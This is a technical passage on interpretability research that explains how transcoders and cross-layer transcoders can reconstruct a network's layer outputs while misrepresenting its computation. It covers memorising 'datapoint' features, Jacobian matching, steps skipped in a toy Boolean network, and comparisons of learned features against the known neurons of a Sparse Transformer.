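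Replacing the three faithful features with the single datapoint feature lowers the tanh penalty more than it would lower the ordinary one. In the version Shabalin and Piotrowski use for their own transcoders, each feature adds λ₁ tanh(4*a*), where *a* is its activation times the length of its decoder vector. The three faithful features each have *a* = 1, so together they add almost exactly 3λ₁. The datapoint feature has a decoder vector of length √3, but it adds only λ₁ because tanh has already flattened out there. With a penalty proportional to *a*, the totals would be 3λ₁ and 1.73λ₁. Researchers had good reasons to choose a penalty closer to a true count of active features, but it gives a stronger incentive to merge three features into one.

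Memorising *p* also reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. A rotated feature such as ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃) outputs 0 on *p* and gives the right answer on (1, 0, 0), but on (0, −1, 0) it returns 1 instead of 0. The trained features are presumably less extreme, but they still have to lose some accuracy. Training produces such features when they reduce the error on *p* by more than they increase it elsewhere.

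Olah measures memorisation by how much better a feature's output on *p* matches *p* as a whole than any single coordinate. If *c* is that output, p̂ is *p* scaled to length 1, and c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the first three entries of *c*, the score is

$$m = \text{ReLU}\big(c \cdot \hat{p} - \max(c_1, c_2, c_3)\big)$$

A faithful feature with the output (1, 0, 0) scores ReLU(0.58 − 1) = 0, while a datapoint feature with the output (1, 1, 1) scores 1.73 − 1 = 0.73. Olah calls the measure crude. It also requires knowing in advance which input to look for, so it would not be easy to apply to a real model.

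### Correct on the input, wrong beside it

With *s* = 1 and *b* = 2, the datapoint feature is p · ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2). The table compares it with the original on the first three coordinates:

| Input | Original | Datapoint feature |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1, 1, 0.5) | (1, 1, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
| (1, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0) |

The reconstruction error on *p* is zero. In the second row, lowering only the third input halves all three outputs, whereas the original MLP lowers only the third output. In the last row, deleting the second input sets the other two outputs to zero. A researcher who traced the computation through this feature would conclude that each output depends on all three inputs, which is false of the original.

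The transcoder's other features might correct some of this, but the average error would barely change either way, because ordinary training inputs almost never come near *p*. Suppose the density is 5%. The datapoint feature is active only if the first three coordinates add up to more than 2. Since no coordinate exceeds 1, all three must be nonzero, which happens in one input out of 8,000. Their sum exceeds 2 in only one out of 48 of those cases, so the feature is active on about one ordinary input in 384,000. For every input on which the feature is active and wrong, a test set from the same distribution would contain thousands of copies of *p*, on which the feature is exact.

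### Comparing slopes with the Jacobian

One way to expose the difference without collecting unusual inputs is to ask how the output would respond to a small change in the input. The *Jacobian* of a layer contains the answer for every pair of coordinates. Its entry in row *i* and column *j* is

$$J_{ij} = \frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_j}$$

or the rate at which output *i* changes as input *j* increases. On the first three coordinates at *p*, the two Jacobians are

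$$J_{\text{orig}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{feature}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Raising the first input by 0.01 raises only the first output of the original by 0.01, while the datapoint feature raises all three. (The remaining coordinates are zero at *p*, where the absolute value has a corner and no derivative.)

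Olah gives a more general reason for looking at Jacobians. The mechanism of a layer is in its weights, but different weights can describe the same mechanism. Renumbering the neurons changes nothing, and neither does doubling a ReLU neuron's input weights while halving its output weights. The Jacobian is unaffected by such changes. For a ReLU layer it is the sum, over the active neurons, of each neuron's output vector times its input vector:

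$$J(x) = \sum_{i\ \text{active}} d_i\, e_i^\top$$

Taken over many inputs, it also records which neurons are active together.

A common way to compare two Jacobians is the *Frobenius cosine similarity*. It treats each matrix as one long list of numbers and computes the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

$$\cos(A, B) = \frac{\sum_{ij} A_{ij} B_{ij}}{\lVert A \rVert_F\, \lVert B \rVert_F}, \qquad \lVert A \rVert_F = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{ij} A_{ij}^2}$$

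For the two matrices above, the numerator is 3, since the only 1s they share are the three on the diagonal. The lengths are √3 and √9 = 3, so the similarity is 3/(3√3) = 0.577, compared with 1 for a perfect match.

A single faithful feature would also score only 0.577. The Jacobian of the feature ReLU(x₁) has a single 1 in the corner, and its cosine with the original's Jacobian is 1/√3. Each active feature contributes a rank-one matrix, meaning that all of its columns are multiples of one vector, and no rank-one matrix has a cosine above 0.577 with this identity matrix. The three faithful features together reach 1. A low cosine can therefore mean that the active features are wrong or that there are too few of them. Shabalin and Piotrowski compute the corresponding upper limit for real transcoders, which makes it possible to tell these two cases apart.

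### Jacobian matching

If the wrong Jacobian gives the datapoint feature away, training can penalise it. Olah's *Jacobian matching* adds this term to the transcoder's loss:

$$\lVert J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}} \rVert_F^2$$

Training on derivatives as well as outputs is an older idea. *DeepLight* (2026), which trains a network to imitate how light travels through tissue, calls it Sobolev training and describes it as an established method. Networks trained this way often generalise better, which is encouraging because the main danger of a datapoint feature is that it may generalise wrongly.

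In a language model, the full matrices are too large to compute at every training step. The Jacobian of one MLP in Gemma 3 4B has 2,560 × 2,560 entries, or about 6.6 million, for every token. Olah therefore uses random vectors *v* and penalises

$$\mathbb{E}_v\, K\, \lVert J_{\text{MLP}}\, v - J_{\text{TC}}\, v \rVert_2^2$$

where the constant *K* depends on how long the vectors are. With entries of +1 or −1 chosen at random, *K* is 1. The product of a Jacobian and a vector gives the change in the output when the input moves a small step along that vector. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026), which studies how activations affect a language model's predictions, explains that automatic differentiation can compute this product directly, without ever building the matrix.

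The toy example shows why the estimate is right on average. The difference between the two Jacobians has six entries of −1 and zeros on the diagonal, so the sum of its squared entries is 6. Multiplying the difference by *v* = (1, 1, 1) gives (−2, −2, −2), whose squared length is 12. Multiplying it by *v* = (1, 1, −1) gives (0, 0, −2), whose squared length is 4. Of the eight possible sign vectors, two give 12 and six give 4, so the average is 6, which equals the sum of squared entries.

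In Olah's experiment with the repeated input, Jacobian matching removed the datapoint feature, but the features for the first three coordinates remained somewhat rotated. The simplified case shows why matching works. If the Jacobian term has weight *w*, the datapoint feature lowers the sparsity penalty by 2λ₁ on each copy of *p* but adds 6*w* to the loss through the Jacobian term. Memorising no longer reduces the total loss once *w* is larger than λ₁/3, however often *p* is repeated, because both changes occur on the same copies.

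### How a transcoder can satisfy the test and stay unfaithful

Jacobian matching does not guarantee that a transcoder learns a procedure more similar to the original MLP's, although the survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) says it forces the transcoder to do so. Olah points to *gradient masking*, a known problem in research on adversarial attacks, where training changes a model's gradients without changing its behaviour much. In a transcoder, this takes the form of a feature with large weights and a strongly negative bias. The feature is barely active, so it adds little to the sparsity penalty, but it has a full effect on the Jacobian.

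In the simplified case, three small features can hide the datapoint feature. Feature *i* has the activation ReLU(x_i − 0.99), which is subtracted from the other two outputs. On *p*, each activation is only 0.01, so the output becomes (0.98, 0.98, 0.98), which is nearly right. But the features' slopes cancel every wrong entry of the datapoint feature's Jacobian, so the total Jacobian is the identity matrix and the cosine rises from 0.577 to 1. The match is worthless because each correction switches off once its coordinate falls below 0.99.

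The transcoder now has four active features on *p*, one more than the faithful solution, so penalising the true count of active features would rule the trick out. But if the penalty is proportional to activation times decoder length, the three corrections together add only 0.04λ₁. Olah found that the tanh penalty helps significantly, since it is closer to a count. In this example, the tanh penalty with Shabalin and Piotrowski's multiplier of 4 raises that figure to 0.17λ₁, which is still far less than the penalty for one fully active feature.

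As another remedy, Olah suggests penalising the size of each feature's contribution to the Jacobian, apparently without having tried it. For an active feature, this size is the length of the encoder vector times the length of the decoder vector. The sizes would total about 7.2 for the datapoint feature and its three corrections, compared with 3 for the three faithful features, so the penalty would favour the faithful solution.

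### Why a perfect match may be the wrong goal

Olah also doubts that a transcoder of a real model should match the Jacobian exactly. If the original model uses superposition, storing many features in few neurons, a feature may be spread over ten neurons that also have other roles. When that feature is active, all ten neurons respond to changes in the input. The Jacobian should then have one large singular value for the feature and nine small ones for the neurons' other roles. (The singular values of a matrix measure how strongly it stretches its input along each of a set of independent directions.) The nine small ones are a side effect of superposition, and a transcoder would need extra features to reproduce them even though they play no part in the computation.

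Suppose the large singular value is 10 and the nine small ones are each 1. A transcoder that captured the intended feature perfectly and ignored the rest would have a cosine of √(100/109), or 0.96. If the small ones were each 3, the cosine would fall to √(100/181), or 0.74, even though the transcoder would be just as good. The size of these side effects in a real MLP is unknown, so there is no fixed cosine above which a transcoder counts as faithful. Comparing two replacements of the same layer is still useful.

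### Jacobians in real models

In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues measured the Jacobian cosine on the 18-layer research model from *Circuit Tracing*. Agreement between transcoders and the original MLPs seemed to get worse as the transcoders grew. This report, also a preliminary one from Anthropic, fits the perturbation tests on the same model, where larger CLTs had lower reconstruction errors but did not respond to changes more faithfully.

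Lindsey and colleagues propose replacing an MLP with a mixture of linear transforms, or MOLT. Each active unit of a MOLT multiplies the whole input by a small matrix, whereas a transcoder feature writes along a single fixed direction. With the same number of active units, MOLTs agreed substantially better with the original Jacobians than transcoders did, and the agreement was more stable as they grew. Part of this advantage is built in, because the rank of a transcoder's Jacobian can't exceed its L0, while a single MOLT unit can have a rank in the hundreds. They offer this explanation themselves. The higher cosine similarity therefore doesn't by itself show that a MOLT's units correspond to anything in the original MLP.

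They also describe something similar to a datapoint feature in real transcoders, which split addition into "lookup table" features for very specific sums, such as one for numbers ending in 6 and 9. Other research suggests that language models arrange numbers geometrically, so that a simple transformation can add them. If so, the lookup features give the right answer for each sum but miss the general rule, much as the datapoint feature is right on *p*. But a lookup feature applies to many different texts, whereas a datapoint feature applies to only one input. Olah would count part of the problem as a lack of simplicity, which makes a model harder to understand but doesn't give false explanations.

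Shabalin and Piotrowski also measured the cosine and found about 0.3 for a transcoder of Gemma 3 4B. Neither team trained its replacements to match Jacobians, and no published transcoder of a language model appears to have been trained this way.

Training a transcoder to match the MLP's Jacobian probably wouldn't take too much compute. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) train one SAE on the input of a language model's MLP and one on its output. They add a loss term that penalises the Jacobian between the two sets of features, so that each output feature depends on few input features. According to a forum summary, *[PAPER] Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, training such a pair takes about twice as long as training a single ordinary SAE, so the Jacobian term adds little to the time needed to train two. But their penalty makes a Jacobian sparse rather than matching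 it to another, so their results don't show whether matching would make transcoders more faithful.

### How far layer-by-layer training limits the problem

Olah also gives a reason to worry less. Different sorting algorithms produce the same sorted list, so a correct result is weak evidence about the method, but they pass through different intermediate states. To sort (3, 2, 1), one algorithm swaps the first and last numbers and is done, while another swaps only neighbours and passes through (2, 3, 1) and (2, 1, 3). If two algorithms had to agree on the contents of memory after every step, they would probably have to be the same algorithm. A set of transcoders is similarly constrained, because each one has to predict the output of its own MLP after a single nonlinear step.

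This is a good argument against large differences, such as a replacement model that solves a problem by an entirely different route through the layers. It is a weaker argument against differences within a step, and the absolute-value network has only one step. The transcoder matched the required output on *p* but computed it differently. The sorting comparison also assumes agreement on every possible list, while training enforces only approximate agreement, and only on the inputs in the data.

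The argument doesn't cover transcoders trained end to end, which don't have to match any intermediate state. It is also weaker for CLTs, which can match every MLP output without computing each one from the previous one.

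## The two-step Boolean network: perfect reconstruction that skips a step

Lange, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, describe a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) that perfectly reconstructed both layers of a Boolean network small enough to write out in full, but left out the second step of the network's computation. The work came from a one-week research sprint, and the abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, reports the same findings. The researchers call their evidence from real language models preliminary.

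### Two XORs and an AND

The network takes four inputs, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, each of which is 1 (true) or −1 (false). It computes (*a* XOR *b*) AND (*c* XOR *d*), where XOR is true if its two inputs differ. It has two MLPs, a residual stream and no attention, and Lange and colleagues set its weights by hand. Layer 0 has four neurons:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a - b - 1), \qquad f = \text{ReLU}(b - a - 1)$$

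$$g = \text{ReLU}(c - d - 1), \qquad h = \text{ReLU}(d - c - 1)$$

Layer 1 has one neuron, which reads the results of layer 0:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$$

If *a* and *b* differ, one of *e* and *f* is 1 and the other is 0. If they are equal, both are 0. The sum *e* + *f* is therefore 1 exactly when *a* XOR *b* is true, and *g* + *h* does the same for *c* and *d*. The output neuron subtracts 1 from the total, so it is positive only if both XORs are true:

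| Input (*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*) | *e* | *f* | *g* | *h* | *i* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | ReLU(1) = 1 | ReLU(−3) = 0 | ReLU(1) = 1 | ReLU(−3) = 0 | ReLU(2 − 1) = 1 |
| (1, 1, 1, −1) | ReLU(−1) = 0 | ReLU(−1) = 0 | ReLU(1) = 1 | ReLU(−3) = 0 | ReLU(1 − 1) = 0 |

Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream, so a researcher can remove one without changing the others. Removing *e*, *f*, *g* and *h* before layer 1 reads them makes *i* zero on every input, which shows that the original network depends on its intermediate results.

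### What the transcoders learned

Lange trained a CLT and a set of PLTs on all 16 possible inputs. The CLT had 32 features per layer and used JumpReLU. Its layer-0 features read the four inputs and have one decoder for each layer's output. Its layer-1 features read the residual stream after the first MLP, which also contains *e* to *h*, and write only to layer 1's output.

With enough pressure towards sparsity, the CLT never activated a layer-1 feature. It reconstructed both outputs perfectly using eight of the 32 layer-0 features, with about two active per input on average. Four of the eight correspond to the four inputs that make the whole expression true, and they write both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four detect when one of the XORs is false and cancel the corresponding intermediate values. When the answer is false, the positive and negative contributions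 to *i* also cancel.

These features work as a lookup table. A tidier version than the one the CLT learned shows how such a table can avoid the second step. Consider the feature

$$\text{ReLU}(a - b + c - d - 3)$$

On (1, −1, 1, −1) the four terms add up to 4 and the activation is 1. Flipping the sign of any value lowers the sum by 2, so the feature is off on the other 15 combinations. Four such features, one for each true combination, give the right *i* every time, and none of them uses *e*, *f*, *g* or *h*.

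The PLTs also reconstructed everything perfectly, but they kept the second step. The PLT for layer 1 gave nonzero encoder weights only to the four intermediate values and was active only when the expression was true. Its loss didn't guarantee this, because the residual stream still contains *a* to *d* at layer 1, and a PLT could have learned the same four lookup features there. Only one of them would be active on each true input, so L0 would be no higher than with the faithful feature.

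Reconstruction error is zero for both kinds of transcoder, so it can't distinguish them. The three protocols that Bushnaq and colleagues used can't distinguish them either, since they all give the same loss when every output is exact.

An intervention does reveal the difference. On the input (1, −1, 1, −1), setting *e* to 0 just before layer 1 reads it lowers the original network's output from 1 to ReLU(0 + 0 + 1 + 0 − 1) = 0. The CLT's output stays at 1, because the layer-0 features that produced it have already read the unaltered inputs.

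### Why an extra decoder is cheap

A CLT resembles one very wide, shallow network. Shallow networks can approximate deep computations, but they usually need many more units, which should encourage a CLT to reproduce the original's intermediate steps. Lange and colleagues respond that the loss penalizes active features but barely penalizes the extra decoders that let a feature skip layers.

The sparsity penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use is

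$$\lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_i \tanh\left(c\, \lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell} \rVert\, a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

where *a* is a feature's activation, *c* is a constant, and the vector inside the length signs is all of the feature's decoder vectors joined end to end. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of *N* layers, the joined vector has length

$$\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2 + \dots + 1^2} = \sqrt{N}$$

Charging for each decoder separately would give *N* instead. Leaving tanh aside for the moment, the costs for an activation of 1 are:

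| Layers written to | Joined decoders | Separate decoders | Added by the last joined decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 2 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 0.27 |
| 12 | 3.46 | 12 | 0.15 |

Representing the same output with a new feature in the later layer would add 1 to the penalty, while extending a feature that already writes to 11 layers so that it writes to a twelfth would add only about 1/7.

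Tanh lowers the penalty for the extra decoder even further. With *c* = 4, the penalty is tanh(4) ≈ 0.9993 for a feature with one decoder and tanh(5.66) ≈ 0.99998 for a feature with two, so the second decoder adds less than a thousandth of what a new feature would. A TopK rule that limits only the number of active features doesn't penalize extra decoders at all.

They can even be an advantage. *Cross-Layer TopK* pools the features of all layers and keeps those with the highest scores, where a feature's score is its activation times the length of its joined decoders. A feature that writes unit vectors to 16 layers therefore gets the same score as a feature that writes a unit vector to one layer and has four times the activation.

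The toy experiment does not cleanly fit the argument that sparsity favours the shortcut, because the trained CLT took the shortcut without being sparser than the original. It used about 2 active features per input on average. If the outputs were left unstandardised, using the original's own neurons as features would need only 1.25: on average one of the four neurons in layer 0 is active, and the output neuron is active on a quarter of the inputs. A complete lookup table, with a separate feature for each of the 12 inputs on which any neuron is active, would need only 0.75. Standardisation may explain the CLT's higher number. Lange shifted and scaled the outputs before training so that errors in both layers would count equally, which left no output at exactly zero. Unless a bias supplies the constant part, some feature has to be active even when all five neurons are off.

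A network with two XORs is also about as favourable to a lookup table as possible. With *n* XORs joined by AND, the two-step design needs 2*n* + 1 neurons, while a table needs a feature for each of the 2ⁿ true combinations:

| XORs | Neurons in two steps | Lookup features for the output |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 10 | 21 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 41 | about 1 million |

The researchers acknowledge that such shortcuts may be infeasible in larger problems. But only one feature in the table is active at a time, so the sparsity penalty doesn't grow with the table. The width of the CLT limits the table's size instead, and Anthropic's CLTs have millions of features.

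### Where the active features are

If a CLT's early features compute what the original model computes in later layers, the CLT should have more active features in its early layers than PLTs do. Lange and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small with 10,000 features per layer, 100 million tokens of web text and an L0 of about 12 to 15 per layer. In the CLT, layer 0 often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. To rule out that layer 0 needs more features anyway, they trained PLTs on the same data with the losses of all layers summed, as in a CLT, and found that the PLTs' active features were spread about evenly across layers.

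*Cross-Layer TopK* makes a newer and larger comparison, on the 36-layer model Qwen3-8B-Base. Its CLT has a budget of 360 active features per token, with no fixed number per layer. Layer 16 gets the most, 14.4, and across the middle layers (5 to 27) the number of features correlates closely with how hard each layer is to reconstruct (0.85). Early layers get more than their difficulty would suggest. Layer 3, for example, is easy to reconstruct but gets 13.8. The last layer gets 0.9, and the paper attributes the low numbers near the end to the help those layers receive from earlier features. A JumpReLU CLT on the same model also peaks in layer 16.

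So the concentration of active features in layer 0 is not a general property of CLTs, although the tendency towards early features appears in both models. That tendency doesn't prove that a CLT skips steps. Researchers adopted CLTs partly so that a concept repeated in many layers would need only one feature, and a CLT that only merged such repeats would also have more active features in early layers.

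In *cross-layer superposition*, several layers contribute to the same feature independently, as if they were one wide MLP, whereas in a *multi-step circuit*, one layer computes an intermediate result and a later layer transforms it. A CLT feature that writes to ten layers summarizes cross-layer superposition well but misrepresents a multi-step circuit, and its decoders could look the same in both cases.

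### Attribution in Gemma 2 2B

A further test used attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, with a public CLT by Hanna and Piotrowski and PLTs from Google's Gemma Scope release. The prompts were divided equally between memorised texts, hand-written prompts and sentences from the internet. (The text gives their number as 60, while the caption of the resulting plot gives 45.) For each layer *n*, the researchers computed the share of positive edge weight that comes from features in layers 0 to *n*:

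$$C(n) = \frac{\sum_{\ell \le n} \sum_{k \in E_\ell} w_k}{\sum_{\ell} \sum_{k \in E_\ell} w_k}$$

Here E_ℓ is the set of positive edges that start from features in layer ℓ, and w_k is the weight of edge *k*. For the PLTs, this share grew roughly linearly with depth. For the CLT, features in layers 0 and 1 accounted for nearly all of the total.

Much of this contrast could come from how a CLT graph counts effects. Ameisen and colleagues note that an edge from a cross-layer feature combines the effects of all its decoders, across all the layers they write to. Suppose ten layers each independently add one unit to the same feature. PLTs would attribute 10% to each layer, while a CLT that represents the feature once would attribute all of it to layer 0. The curves would look much like those for Gemma even though the CLT had skipped nothing. The comparison also uses replacement layers from two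 separate projects, so their training was not matched as it was in the GPT-2 experiment.

### The licence prompt

The most concrete evidence is a single prompt from the MIT licence, a software licence that appears in many online projects. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" with near certainty.

The PLT graph has two important groups of features in late layers. One promotes forms of "sell", such as "sold" and "selling". The other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes present-tense verbs in general, such as "edit" and "bake". Together they favour "sell". Lange and colleagues interpret this as general grammar plus a few memorised corrections.

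The CLT graph also has a feature for "sell" words and one that fires on the commas in this particular list. Both connect mainly to features in layers 0 and 1, which either identify single tokens or fire almost all the time. This suggests that the model has memorised the passage and uses no general grammar here. The researchers found no counterpart to the present-tense features.

The researchers then tested whether those features are specific to the licence. They had a language model write 20 prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and 20 without. The features fired in the expected place on 11 of the prompts with lists and on none of those without. They also fired on an invented licence. Suppressing them changed the model's prediction from "sell" to "selling" in the real licence and produced forms such as "publishing" in the invented one. Because the features fire outside the MIT licence,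 the researchers argue, a CLT that merges them into an early feature that recognises the licence removes a real intermediate step. Merging them would have been reasonable if they had fired only on that licence.

The firing pattern is stronger evidence than the suppression result. The suppressed features are in layers 22 and 25 of a 26-layer model, and their decoders directly raise the scores of present-tense verbs, so subtracting those decoders would favour other verb forms whether or not the original model computes anything like the features. The firing pattern at least shows that the residual stream carries information about verb lists in ordinary text, though it doesn't show that the model uses that information to complete the licence.

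Nobody knows how Gemma produces the word, so there is no ground truth for deciding between the two graphs. The CLT may have omitted a grammatical step, or the model may use a shallow lookup and the PLTs may have added the step. One commenter objected that the case might show only that this CLT missed a feature. Lange replied that missing such features was the claim, that the loss encourages it, and that more case studies were under way. A single prompt can't show whether the loss caused any omission or it happened by chance. Lange also mentions an unexplained finding that CLTs fail on memorised sequences, which should be the easiest. If so, a memorised licence is a poor test of typical CLT behaviour.

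### Does faithfulness mean more than generalising alike?

Another commenter wanted to see inputs on which the toy CLT and the original give different outputs, such as values other than 1 and −1. To this commenter, faithfulness means behaving alike on unfamiliar inputs. Lange agreed that a faithful replacement should do this, but thought faithfulness required more. For example, one model might multiply *x* by *y* by adding up *y* copies of *x*, while another might use the method taught in school. They would give the same answer for every pair of numbers but take different steps to reach it. The commenter replied that unfaithfulness matters only to the extent that it leads to wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs.

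The proposed check might not expose the shortcut. Take the tidy lookup table from above, with four features for the output, and add four layer-0 features that copy *e*, *f*, *g* and *h*. This CLT has no features in layer 1, yet it matches both layers exactly for all inputs between −1 and 1, not just at the 16 corners. To see why, let *p* be the distance between *a* and *b*, and *q* the distance between *c* and *d*. In this range neither exceeds 2. The original computes

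$$i = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(p - 1) + \text{ReLU}(q - 1) - 1\big)$$

Neither inner term can exceed 1, so *i* is positive only if both terms are positive, and then it equals *p* + *q* − 3. The lookup feature with the matching signs computes the same value, ReLU(*p* + *q* − 3), and the other three features are off.

The two differ on inputs further out. On (1.5, −1.5, 1, 1), the original gives *e* = 2 and *i* = 1, while every lookup feature gives 0. Lange's CLT has different features and might fail sooner, but the example supports the view that two mechanisms can agree over a whole range of new inputs.

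Setting *e* to zero in the middle of the computation gives layer 1 an input it never received in training, and in this case the original and the shortcut make different predictions. The skipped step therefore matters even to someone who cares only about correct predictions, if they want to know what happens when they edit or steer the model. If they only want to predict its output on ordinary text, the skipped step may never matter.

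The commenter who had questioned the licence example also thought a one-layer CLT could be faithful in the toy network, because a single MLP can compute the whole function, and asked whether it mattered that the CLT lacked the second step. Lange replied that no one-layer CLT can be faithful to a circuit with two separate steps, and that the purpose of a CLT is to teach researchers how the original solved the task, not to reconstruct it perfectly. Lange's argument is stronger, because circuit tracing presents its graphs as the steps a model took. A one-layer account describes the function correctly but is wrong about what layer 1 reads.

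### Detecting and preventing skipped steps

The simplest warning sign Lange and colleagues propose is an uneven L0, with many active features in early layers and few in late ones. The Qwen result shows the limits of this sign, since a CLT can favour early layers even when its L0 peaks in the middle layers. A more reliable sign is a layer where the original model clearly has active neurons but the CLT has no active features. Comparing the CLT and PLT graphs for the same prompt can also reveal discrepancies, though it doesn't show which graph is right.

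The cleanest test is to cut the connection between two layers in the original model. If the layers only contribute to the same feature in parallel, the behaviour should survive. If the later layer depends on the earlier one's result, the behaviour should break, as it does in the toy network when *e* to *h* disappear. In a real model, this test requires knowing which direction carries the intermediate result. The outcome is also harder to interpret when an early layer writes a feature and a later layer reads and amplifies it, as may happen in the chain of Copenhagen features in the PLT graph of *Circuit Tracing*. Cutting the connection then removes the amplification, even though the later layer computed nothing new.

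The researchers had not systematically tested any remedy when they published, but they thought the most promising one was to penalize each decoder separately, so that the penalty for writing to *N* layers scales with *N* instead of √*N*. A commenter had already tried something similar while training CLTs for Qwen 3, by summing the lengths of a feature's decoders inside the penalty. This had little effect on how the active features were spread over the layers. It also widened the range of decoder lengths, which made the constant inside the tanh harder to set. The commenter suggested an extra penalty on decoder lengths might help.

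The shape of tanh offers a likely explanation for the weak effect. With *c* = 4 and an activation of 1, a feature with two unit decoders costs tanh(5.66) under the usual penalty and tanh(8) under the new one, and both are practically 1. Adding up the lengths changes little once tanh has flattened out. To charge *N* for *N* layers, the penalty would have to apply tanh to each decoder and then add the results:

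$$\lambda \sum_{\ell'} \tanh\left(c\, \lVert w_i^{\ell \to \ell'} \rVert\, a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

where the sum runs over the layers ℓ′ that the feature writes to. The trial therefore doesn't refute the argument about decoder costs. But this version would also charge the full price for a concept that really does persist through many layers, and so give up part of the reason for using a CLT.

Limiting how far a feature can write, for example to the next five layers, involves a similar trade-off. It would prevent long jumps and reduce the computation needed for training, because an 80-layer model would need decoders for about 400 pairs of layers instead of 3,240. But it would not have helped in the toy network, where the shortcut spans two neighbouring layers. A penalty on uneven L0 would discourage that shortcut, but it might also force features into layers that do very little. Shabalin and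 Piotrowski find that CLT features unlike any of the original model's neurons write mostly to later layers. This finding is relevant to the last proposal, a loss term that rewards features for tracking the activations of neurons in each layer. The term would favour a feature that behaves like *i* in the toy network, but it would help in a language model only if the neurons themselves are units worth recovering.

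## The Sparse Transformer: comparing learned features with known neurons

Lange and colleagues could tell that their cross-layer transcoder had skipped a step because they had built the network by hand. Nobody normally knows the true parts of a language model trained on real text. Korznikov and colleagues designed the Sparse Transformer, which learns to predict text as other language models do, but each of its MLP outputs is a sum of a few known vectors. Researchers can therefore check whether a transcoder has found those vectors.

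### A language model with known parts

The Sparse Transformer has five layers and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. Its training text was TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories generated by GPT-4. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons and computes

$$\text{MLP}(x) = V_{\text{out}}\,\text{TopK}(\text{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}\,x))$$

with K = 8, so only the eight most active neurons fire on each token. Every neuron has an input vector (a row of V_in), which determines when it fires, and an output vector (a column of V_out), which it adds to the residual stream. If S is the set of the eight active neurons, the output is exactly

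$$y = \sum_{i \in S} a_i\, v_i$$

where a_i is a neuron's activation and v_i its output vector. Researchers hope to find this kind of sum in ordinary MLPs when they train transcoders and SAEs. A TopK transcoder with 8,192 features and K = 8 has essentially the same form as this MLP, so it could copy the layer with zero error.

The neurons are also fairly easy to interpret. Korznikov and colleagues had a language model describe each of 100 neurons from the texts that activate it most, then use the description to predict which of 20 other texts activate it. It was right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary model with the same prediction loss and 50% for guessing. One neuron in the middle layer fires where a story states its moral, and one in the last layer fires on loud noises. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons on their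 own give "eat" about 95% of the probability that the full model gives it.

### Mean-max cosine similarity

To compare learned features with the true neurons, Korznikov and colleagues use *mean-max cosine similarity*, or MMCS. For each true vector, they find the learned vector with the highest cosine, and then they average these cosines over all N true vectors:

$$\text{MMCS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j \cos(u_i, r_j)$$

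Here the u_i are the true vectors and the r_j are the learned ones. The measure comes from earlier work on SAEs, including Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, which tested whether a simple SAE could recover known features from artificial data.

Suppose the true vectors are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and a replacement has learned (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.8, 0.6). The true vectors' highest cosines with any learned vector are 1 and 0.8, so the MMCS, which is their mean, is 0.9. Suppose a second replacement has learned (0.71, 0.71, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Its first vector lies halfway between the two true vectors and has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so the MMCS is 0.71 even though the replacement has learned neither true vector.

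MMCS allows this because several true vectors can share the same best match. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a set of artificial data for testing SAEs, uses a stricter measure that pairs each true vector with a different learned one. Under this measure, the second replacement would score only 0.35, the average of 0.71 and 0.

MMCS should also be compared with a baseline of about 0.24 rather than zero. By a rough calculation, the closest of 8,192 random vectors in 256 dimensions has that cosine with any given vector, so a replacement that had learned nothing would get about the same score.

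### Ten replacements of one layer

Korznikov and colleagues trained transcoders and SAEs on the middle layer's MLP, always with 8,192 features. They varied the number of active features and also tried BatchTopK and a design called *Matryoshka*. A Matryoshka transcoder or SAE has nested groups of features, and each group has to reconstruct the output on its own, which pushes the smallest group towards common, general patterns. The table gives the average of three runs, with transcoder errors in ascending order:

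| Setting | Transcoder: NMSE | Transcoder: MMCS, input vectors | Transcoder: MMCS, output vectors | SAE: NMSE | SAE: MMCS, output vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, K = 16 | 0.0068 | 0.593 | 0.720 | 0.0247 | 0.469 |
| TopK, K = 8 | 0.0094 | 0.564 | 0.709 | 0.0358 | 0.464 |
| BatchTopK, K = 8 | 0.0099 | 0.564 | 0.701 | 0.0451 | 0.411 |
| TopK, K = 4 | 0.0237 | 0.493 | 0.661 | 0.0681 | 0.378 |
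| Matryoshka, K = 8 | 0.0361 | 0.422 | 0.559 | 0.0528 | 0.365 |

The paper does not specify the divisor for NMSE, but all ten replacements have the same target, so the choice of divisor shouldn't affect comparisons within the table. An SAE takes the MLP's output as its input, so its encoder vectors have no counterpart among the neurons' input vectors, and the table therefore leaves them out.

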